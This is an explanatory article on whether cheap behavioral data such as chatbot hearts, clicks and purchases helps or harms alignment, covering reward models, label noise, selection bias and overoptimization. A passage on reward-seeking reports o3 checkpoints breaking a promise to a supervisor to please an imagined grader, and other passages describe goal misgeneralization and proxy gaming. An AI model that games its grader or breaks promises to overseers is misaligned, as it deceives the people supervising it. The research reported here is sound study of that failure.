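# Does abundant low-quality behavioral data help or hurt in training aligned models?

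## What is behavioral data, and how does a model learn a goal from it?

Behavioral data are records of what people did, such as which links they clicked, what they bought, which payments they made, how long they watched a video, and how they reacted to a chatbot's reply. Companies collect these records while running their services and use them to train machine-learning models, from the systems that rank products in an online shop to the large language models behind chatbots. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and one of its questions is whether a model trained on behavioral data learns the goal its builders had in mind.

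One example of behavioral data is the heart that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million replies from that chatbot, labeling each 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not. A heart is about as clear a sign of approval as a product log contains, but it doesn't show whether the reply was accurate, or whether the user followed the advice and later regretted it. It may have little to do with the reply, since users often gave hearts to close a conversation on a warm note. The zeros are even less clear, because users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, and most zeros probably mean only that the user did not bother.

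A purchase is no easier to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, a classic paper on recommending items from past behavior, Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out that a customer may have bought an item as a gift or been disappointed by it, and that a television viewer may be asleep. They add that a larger number in such a log does not mean a stronger preference. A person may watch a favorite film once and a pleasant series every week. The repeated viewing makes it more certain that the person likes the series, but is weak evidence of how much.

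Records like these are *implicit feedback* when someone treats the behavior as a sign of approval or disapproval even though nobody asked the person for a judgment. Han and colleagues class the heart as implicit feedback, and it fits this definition because nobody asks Meta's users to judge each reply. Usage varies, though, and Hu and colleagues class a thumbs-up button as explicit feedback. *Curated data* are data that someone selected, checked or labeled under stated rules to fit a purpose, such as pairs of chatbot replies that trained annotators compared using written guidelines. The *intended objective* is what the builders want the model to achieve, such as good help for users. They can seldom measure it directly, so they train on a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure, such as the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues call hearts "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimize users'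 real satisfaction.

Curated labels are proxies too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a labeler may reward a confident but wrong answer. Han and colleagues object instead that expert annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users. If they are right, an annotation team can follow its guidelines perfectly and still steer the model toward something users do not want.

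### Four defects under one name

People who call a dataset "low quality" may mean any of four problems, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

The mildest flaw is random label noise, meaning errors unrelated to the content, such as a user accidentally putting a heart on the wrong message. Systematic label error is worse because it favors or penalizes certain kinds of content or people. For example, users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, and the model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts sometimes marked down proper refusals as a result. More records help with random noise, since unrelated errors tend to cancel, but they don't reduce the bias against refusals.

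Behavioral data can also have missing cases. Hu and colleagues observe that a person who never watched a program may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and the log looks the same either way. Selection bias occurs when some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or labeled. Finally, poor content is a fault in the material itself, whatever its label, such as duplicated entries, half-empty tables, spam, or text full of mistakes. A user can sincerely put a heart on a factually wrong reply, in which case the record of the user's reaction is correct but the content is bad.

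### The argument over China's data

Much of the public interest in behavioral data comes from a 2017 argument by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the analyst Paul Triolo that China's records of daily life would put it ahead in AI. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), they estimated that Chinese consumers paid for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did, and called the resulting data advantage "insurmountable by other countries". Matt Sheehan replied in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that quantity is only one of five things that matter, alongside depth (how many sides of a person's life the records cover), quality, diversity and access. According to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, he rated the two countries level on quantity, China ahead on depth and access, and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. Sheehan called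 the ratings relatively subjective.

The dispute continues. *The People's Republic of Data*, an August 2026 staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the datasets on China's local data exchanges as "often duplicative and low quality" and reports that 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. Those findings cover public marketplaces and government portals. China's big technology companies keep their transaction records private, so the brief gives no reason to think that payment logs are equally poor. In any case, it identifies industrial and physical-world data as China's most likely advantage. Both sides of the dispute focus mostly on how data affects a model's abilities. A very capable model can still pursue the wrong goal, and how much data quality contributes to that depends on how the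 builders use the data.

### Three roles for the same record

The builders may only want the model to predict the data. Language models learn to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. A model pretrained on payment histories learns to guess the next payment. For this purpose, a purchase that the customer regretted is still accurate data, because a model that expects it has learned something true about people. Corrupt or duplicated data does harm the model, as does the absence of whole groups of cases. Prediction alone also gives the model no aim of being useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then goes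 on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

The data can also serve as text to imitate. A pretrained model already imitates its training text whenever it generates, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, concentrates the imitation on chosen examples. Asked for the capital of France, a model fresh from pretraining may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is essentially the same in both stages. But in fine-tuning, unlike in pretraining, the builders want the model to behave like its examples, so rudeness or falsehood in the text becomes a fault in the model's behavior.

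The data's remaining role is to measure success. A heart, a sale or an annotator's choice counts in favor of the model's output, and training makes similar outputs more common. The regretted purchase is harmless when the model only has to predict it, but when it counts as success, it pushes the model toward causing more purchases that people regret. Systematic error does its most direct harm in this role because it becomes part of the goal.

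### From comparisons to a reward

For language models the usual way to turn human judgments into a measure of success is a *reward model*, a model that learns to score outputs. The procedure, as Lambert sets it out, begins with a prompt and two replies, A and B. A labeler picks the better one. The builders then take a language model and give it a small extra layer that produces a single number, the score r, for a prompt and reply together. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the labeler's choice:

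P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler would choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31; if B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the labeler's choice a lower probability.

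Over many labelers, the upward and downward pulls balance when the predicted share of choices matches the real share. If 73 percent of labelers prefer A, a reward model that can fit that pair exactly will score A one point higher, whatever their reasons. The score reflects only what labelers choose and how reliably they choose it, so A would get the same one-point lead if it were false and 73 percent of labelers believed it because it was confidently worded.

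Behavioral data seldom include pairs of replies to compare, because a user normally sees one reply and either reacts to it or doesn't. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate, from a reply and its conversation, the probability that the reply would receive a heart. Hearts were so rare that the researchers had to enrich the training set until one example in ten had one. The classifier still gives each reply a score, which can be used in the same way as a score learned from comparisons.

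That work is *reinforcement learning*, training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The language model receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. This cycle then repeats. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method many later models followed, used about 31,000 prompts at this stage. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives", and their errors matter so much because no person needs to judge the new replies. This is also why the method costs little to run at scale.

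Builders usually add a restraint. Instead of the average score alone, the algorithm maximizes

average score − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple form: the probability of each reply is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Return to replies A and B, one point apart, and suppose that the model was at first equally likely to write either. With β at 0.5, A becomes about 7 times as likely as B. With β at 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A 73 percent majority among labelers has turned into near certainty in what the model writes. A modest lean in the labels can thus become a strong habit, and if the builders push the proxy far enough the intended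 objective stops improving or gets worse, which is called *overoptimization*.

### Wrong signals and wrong lessons

Here, a model is *aligned* if it pursues the intended objective rather than just the proxy. When the two favor the same behavior, we can't tell from watching the model which one it is pursuing. We can tell only when they favor different behavior, such as when a user asks for something dangerous and the model should refuse, even though the user won't give the refusal a heart.

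A model can fail this test for two reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the first goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what the builders want and the model pursues it faithfully. For example, a chatbot might learn from hearts to avoid refusing. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which the model learns a goal that looks right during training but proves wrong afterwards. This can happen even when the training signal is correct. In the standard example, a game-playing agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there whether or not the coin was there.

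Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*, including one that is particularly relevant to curated data. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of asking for the values of unknown variables and then computing a sum. Every example was correct and had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both "ask when you need to" and "always ask first", because none showed a problem without unknowns.

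More varied experience can fix this. In another of their experiments, an agent in a simple grid world collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly as it should. These are toy settings, but they provide a serious argument for abundant data, because a vast log may contain unusual situations that a small, careful set omits. The argument works only if the signal is right in those situations. For example, a million more refusals that received no hearts would not teach the chatbot to refuse when it should.

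Even with varied data and correct rewards, a model may wrongly learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Such a model does well in training whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the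 model came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on.

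## When does more data cancel errors in the labels?

A model can learn the wrong goal from correct labels, as the agent in the coin game did. In behavioral data, many of the labels are also wrong. People usually defend using them by saying that errors cancel out with enough records, which is true of random errors, though it can take a great many records. Whether errors cancel matters most for labels that are used to measure success, such as a heart or an annotator's choice.

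### The price of random errors

Imagine that many people compare two replies, A and B. Write +1 for a label that favors A and −1 for a label that favors B. Now let each label flip with probability p, regardless of what the replies contain. A label that should be +1 stays +1 with probability 1 − p and turns into −1 with probability p, so its average value is

(1 − p) × (+1) + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

In the same way, a label that should be −1 averages −(1 − 2p). Random flips therefore multiply the average by 1 − 2p, which keeps its sign as long as p is below one half. In the earlier pair, 73 percent of labelers preferred A, so the average was 0.46. If 30 percent of the labels flip, the average drops to 0.184, which corresponds to 59 percent for A. A reward model fitted to the noisy labels would still put A ahead, but by 0.37 points instead of 1 point.

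Noisier labels mean that builders need more of them. The average of n noisy labels has a random error of about 1/√n, and builders can trust its sign only when the average is much larger than that error. If noise shrinks the average to a tenth of its size, the random error has to shrink to a tenth as well, which takes 100 times as many labels. In general, if a fraction p of the labels is flipped, builders need about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many. That means 1.6 times as many with 10 percent flipped, about 6 times with 30 percent, 25 times with 40 percent and 100 times with 45 percent. At 50 percent no quantity is enough, and beyond that more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The rule is most accurate for pairs on which people are closely divided. Where nearly everyone agrees, clean labels vary very little, so noise raises the number of labels needed by more than the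 rule predicts.

This is the best argument for cheap data. If random flips were the only flaw in cheap labels, those with a 30 percent error rate would be a better buy than clean labels whenever they cost less than a sixth as much, and a click costs far less than that.

That calculation concerns an average, though, and a large neural network might memorize the wrong labels individually instead of averaging them. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this on image classifiers in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, adding more and more randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 91 percent of clean test images correctly with 100 random labels for every correct one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 by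 chance alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85 percent with 10 random labels for every correct one.

The reason is much the same as for the average. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from the small surplus of correct labels consistently point the same way. With very large batches, the noise made the averaged adjustments smaller but didn't change their direction.

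The amount of data needed was also close to what the rule predicts. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels in a set of 22,000 when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 in a set of 510,000 when there were 50. The share of informative labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of about 4.6. Under the rule, the total should grow by the square of that factor, or about 21-fold, and it grew 23-fold.

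The errors in these experiments could depend on the true class of an image but not on the image itself. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors toward particular wrong classes, and accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. They add that clean labels always beat the same number of noisy ones. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with K classes and errors spread evenly among them, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the amount of data grows without limit, as long as the error rate stays below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 90 percent for ten digits but only 50 percent for a choice between two replies.

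### Noise in preference labels

Reward modeling is harder than classifying digits, because the difference between two replies can be slight and the model must also judge replies unlike those it trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the largest recent test. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges and scored pairs of replies to 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, had the small reward model pick the best of N replies, and looked up the large model's score for that pick.

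In one version the higher-scoring reply always won the comparison, and in another the researchers picked each winner at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. This changed 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels. The flips fell mostly on near-ties, since a reply three points ahead would lose only 5 percent of the time. If they had fallen evenly on all pairs, then by the rule above, training would need about nine times as much data.

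The small models kept improving with more noisy comparisons, following a curve of nearly the same shape as without noise. For the smallest model, a single formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores with clean labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the noisy runs need more comparisons before the errors average out. The test conditions favored adding more data, since the reward model's loss assumes exactly the kind of noise that the researchers added, and accidental hearts and careless clicks may not produce that kind of noise.

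In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used cruder noise and a fixed amount of data. Their training set, HelpSteer2, holds 8,677 comparisons that people rated on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the ratings with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version. They then measured how often each model picked the better of two replies on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 50 percent.

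| Ratings replaced at random | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 53.2 |

Scores fell most on Reasoning and on Chat Hard, which consists of chat pairs that are difficult to tell apart. With half the ratings replaced, Reasoning fell 18.5 points, Chat Hard 9 and Safety only 2. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which survives more corruption. That fits the arithmetic, because noise shrinks every signal by the same factor, so the weakest become undetectable first. The individual scores are unreliable, however. The Reasoning score rose again when the share of ratings replaced went from 50 to 75 percent,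 and it was still 67 percent when every rating was random. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the average score did not change when a quarter of the ratings were replaced, and it fell 2.5 points when half were.

Replacing three quarters of the ratings leaves a quarter of the signal, so by the inverse-square rule the 8,677 comparisons were then worth roughly 540 clean ones. By that estimate, an average score of 72 percent is respectable. The experiment measures the damage from random noise, but the researchers did not test whether adding data would recover the lost points.

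They also tried what they call "systematic shift noise", which moved each rating one step up or one step down with equal chance. It did almost no harm, and the RewardBench average was 84.6 percent even when they shifted every rating. A one-step shift can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but never into "worse", and the upward and downward shifts cancel on average. This is mild random noise in the sense used here, so the result doesn't show whether errors that lean one way are also harmless.

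### Errors that do not cancel

A dataset with a low overall error rate can still teach a model the opposite of what it should learn in some cases. Suppose that users' labels are wrong 10 percent of the time on ordinary replies but 60 percent of the time on justified refusals, and that such refusals make up 2 percent of the log. The overall error rate is only 11 percent. For justified refusals, however, the factor 1 − 2p equals −0.2, so the labels are wrong on average, and each additional record trains the model more strongly against refusing.

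Selection bias can mislead a model even when every label is accurate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error it causes. Take a population of N people, n of whom appear in the records, and write f = n/N for the recorded share. Then

average in the records − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population. The middle term depends only on the share of people recorded, and it is zero when the records cover everyone. The last term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's opinion and whether that person appears in the records. In a random sample ρ is tiny, typically around 1/√N. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset as long as people's opinions are recorded correctly.

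Meng applied it to the 2016 presidential election in the United States. He supposed that all the polls together had reached 1 percent of the 231,557,000 eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people, and that support for Donald Trump stood at 50 percent. Now let Trump's supporters be slightly less willing to answer, so that 0.95 percent of them respond compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. These percentages are *propensities*: the probability that a person who holds an opinion acts in a way that leaves a record. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point makes ρ about −0.005, and the error is

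−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025.

The polls would put Trump at 47.5 percent. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) when n is 400, so the 2.3 million records are worth about as much as 400 random ones. The correlation is realistic in size, since Meng found one of about −0.005 when he compared a large election survey with the actual results.

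Collecting more of the same data would not help. If the polls reached twice as many people, with response rates of 1.9 and 2.1 percent, Trump's share of the responses would still be 47.5 percent, and the 4.6 million records would still be only as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the same proportions held until half of all eligible voters had responded, 115 million people would give the same wrong answer. Only the apparent precision would improve. With 2.3 million records, the conventional margin of error is 0.06 percentage points, but the truth lies about 76 standard errors from the estimate.

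The gap has to close eventually, because no group can respond at a rate above 100 percent. But even a small bias is very hard to overcome until the sample is nearly complete. People expect the gap to close sooner than it does, as the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains. A sample that covers 99 percent of a population is almost free of error even if its selection was biased, so it seems that any sample should become steadily more accurate as it grows toward 99 percent.

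Survey estimates of vaccination in India in 2021 can be checked against official records. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated the share of adults with a first dose, with an average error of 37 percent even after its analysts had reweighted the answers. A designed survey with about 2,700 respondents had an average error of 14 percent.

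High coverage can still beat careful sampling. Meng compared a 1 percent survey in which 60 percent of people respond with administrative records covering 80 percent of the population. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is about 26 times as large as the survey's. Company logs often have even better coverage for some purposes. A shop records every purchase on its site, so its data on what customers bought there has no selection error. Selection error becomes a problem when builders treat the people who react as a sample of everyone, because hearts are rare and users choose which messages get one.

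### Searching for the highest score

So far, the labels only had to average out to the right value. Training requires more than that, because it searches for the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score high either because it is good or because its score is overestimated.

Suppose the proxy score is a reply's true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A builder generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of the two parts add up, so the proxy's standard deviation is √2, and the winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because the true value and the error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average. The winner's true value therefore averages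 about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the builder had chosen by true value.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the real share of the gain when the variances differ. The share is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the proxy. More labels can raise this share when the error comes from random label noise. Four times as many labels cut the error's variance to a quarter, which raises the real share from 50 to 80 percent and the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. More labels do not reduce error that comes from a habit the labelers share, such as a taste for confident wording.

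Independent normal errors make the search less efficient, but searching more replies still helps. The best of 10,000 replies has an average proxy score of 5.45 and an average true value of 2.72, which is still higher than the true value of the best of 100. The true value stops rising or falls only if something else goes wrong.

A few errors may be enormous. Suppose that one reply in a thousand triggers a glitch in the reward model that adds anything from 100 to 10,000 points. Among 100 replies, there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one glitch. Among 10,000 replies, a glitch is nearly certain, and the highest-scoring reply is the one with the biggest glitch. Its true value is about average, so the builder would have done about as well by picking a reply at random.

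*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the general case. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty (which discourages moving away from the starting model) far enough raises the true value to any desired level. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, there are models with an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and no more true value than the starting model.

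The KL penalty fails here if a model raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above some very high level t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so the average score goes up by about c. The penalty is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability grew. If the tail is heavy, such outputs were not extremely rare to begin with, and the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The penalty then shrinks toward zero as t rises, while the gain in score stays at about c. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them.

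Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 chatbot replies looked roughly normally distributed. A search for strings with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would have gained 0.03 points while adding 13 units of KL. That is reassuring for models of this size, though nobody can search all possible strings. Some behavioral proxies are bounded, such as the predicted probability of a heart, which cannot exceed 1. Others, such as money spent and hours watched, have no ceiling and often have very long tails. Builders can cap them, but then training gives the model no incentive to pursue rare large gains or avoid rare large losses, which may also be a mistake.

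Errors can also mislead a search when they don't have heavy tails. In an example from the same paper, the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value, but they are large for middling outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. A search for extreme scores then picks middling outputs, because their scores can have large errors, and the true value of what it finds never rises above a modest limit. So besides averaging zero, the errors must have a size unrelated to the quality of the output.

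### How far a builder can push a reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the design that Aouad and colleagues later scaled up. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labelers and labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the replies had actually improved. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

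They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When a builder picks the best of n replies, the gold score follows

d × (α − β × d),

and under reinforcement learning it follows

d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so builders could optimize against them further before the gold score began to fall. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

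The best-of-100 calculation shows that independent noise cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Two years later, Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible view after finding light tails. They concluded that the errors must depend on the true value, perhaps because strong optimization produces features that the proxy rewards and people dislike.

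The labels in the 2022 experiments contained no noise, because the reply with the higher gold score always won. Overoptimization appeared anyway, purely because a limited model had learned from a limited sample. With more comparisons, a proxy with 12 million parameters reached higher gold scores and overoptimized less, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The comparisons also had to be new. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, so training on a log whose labels favor the wrong thing would add a second source of overoptimization.

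*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The exact form is less certain, because a quadratic curve in d had a similar error. The decline remained after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers.

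The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of data, and here Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula. In their model, the most that any method can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards. (The full version also multiplies M by the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt.) The logarithm has an intuitive origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and a method that knows nothing about any other reply can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of m normal draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect knowledge of all 2M replies pays off slowly.

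For the smallest proxy and clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root specifically. M rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons in the experiments. If peak scores kept growing with the square root of log M, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

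The formula also limits how hard a builder should optimize. The KL budget should grow with log M, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more units of KL. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The researchers tested this with a model's judgments rather than people's, and they selected among existing replies instead of training a new language model. The label noise was also random, so the results do not extend to labels that are consistently biased in one direction.

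### Which facts about a dataset decide

Whether more data helps depends first on the error rate within each category that matters, such as refusals or medical questions. More records will bring out the right answer in any category where correct labels outnumber wrong ones, though the number needed rises steeply as the error rate nears one half. Where most labels are wrong, more records make the model worse. It also matters whose opinions the records capture, so the builders need to know whether people who hold one opinion are more likely to leave a record than people who hold another, and what share of everyone the records cover.

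For a reward model, errors on the outputs that optimization will favor also matter, and those outputs are often rare in the log. A million records of ordinary replies provide little evidence about whether the proxy overrates a highly unusual one. Only distinct cases count as more data, since repeated passes over old comparisons added nothing in the OpenAI experiments.

Builders can read only the number of distinct cases from the log itself. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has left a record. Estimating error rates requires some trusted labels for comparison, and loss functions that correct for noise need those rates as an input. Estimating the rates takes far less data than training does. With 400 carefully checked examples, drawn at random from all the cases of one kind, builders can estimate the error rate for that kind to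 within about 5 percentage points. More data can overcome an error rate of 40 percent but not one of 60 percent, and this estimate is precise enough to tell the two apart.

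## Do clicks and purchases show what people want?

Builders can estimate an error rate by checking a few hundred labels, but only if the checkers know the right answers. They know what a handwritten digit is, but the right answer for a click is whether the person wanted the item, which builders can judge from what people do or what they say. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences* and those people report when asked *stated preferences*. The difference between the two matters when builders use clicks and purchases to measure success, but not when a model only has to predict the next click.

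### The case for behavior

The main argument for trusting behavior is that people give something up when they choose. Buying a book takes money and reading it takes an evening, but saying in a survey that you love Russian novels takes neither. If someone who says this buys only thrillers, their purchases seem better evidence of their taste than their survey answer.

Surveys have errors too. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note that economists have often prioritized choices over stated preferences, because stated preferences may not predict behavior and people may say what they think the researchers want to hear. People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it, the same selection bias that skewed the election polls. Some tastes are also hard to report, because a person may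 not know they like a kind of music until a service plays it to them.

The argument from price is much stronger for purchases than for clicks, though, because a click takes about a second and people often click without deciding to.

### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of people whose choices don't match their own wishes. They compare such a person to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims to benefit users, regardless of advertising revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

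Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views posts one at a time. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value of v from each post while it is interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. Every post also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

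A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, it gains v − W per post. After that, the impulsive self may keep the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each at a cost of W. Together,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The reflective self can foresee all this, so if the average benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and compare four kinds of content:

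| Content | p | q | Posts per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop viewing | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 to 19 posts in both the second and third rows, but the user's benefit nearly doubles in one and nearly disappears in the other. The platform can't tell the two apart from session lengths, even with a randomized experiment, because the experiment would measure the same lengths. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions approach 20 posts, where the benefit reaches zero. Raising p any further makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

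The usual case is probably less extreme, since posts that are hard to stop viewing are often more enjoyable too. If the value of each post rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.68, and sessions lengthen from 10 to about 12 posts. Engagement is a useful proxy up to that point and a harmful one beyond it, where the benefit falls as sessions lengthen and reaches zero at about 29 posts. When OpenAI's researchers optimized language models against a reward model, scores from a separate judge rose and then fell in the same way.

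Session length can also miss real improvements. In the first row of the table, raising v from 2 to 3 would double the user's benefit but leave the session at 10 posts, so a platform that tracked only length would have no reason to make the change.

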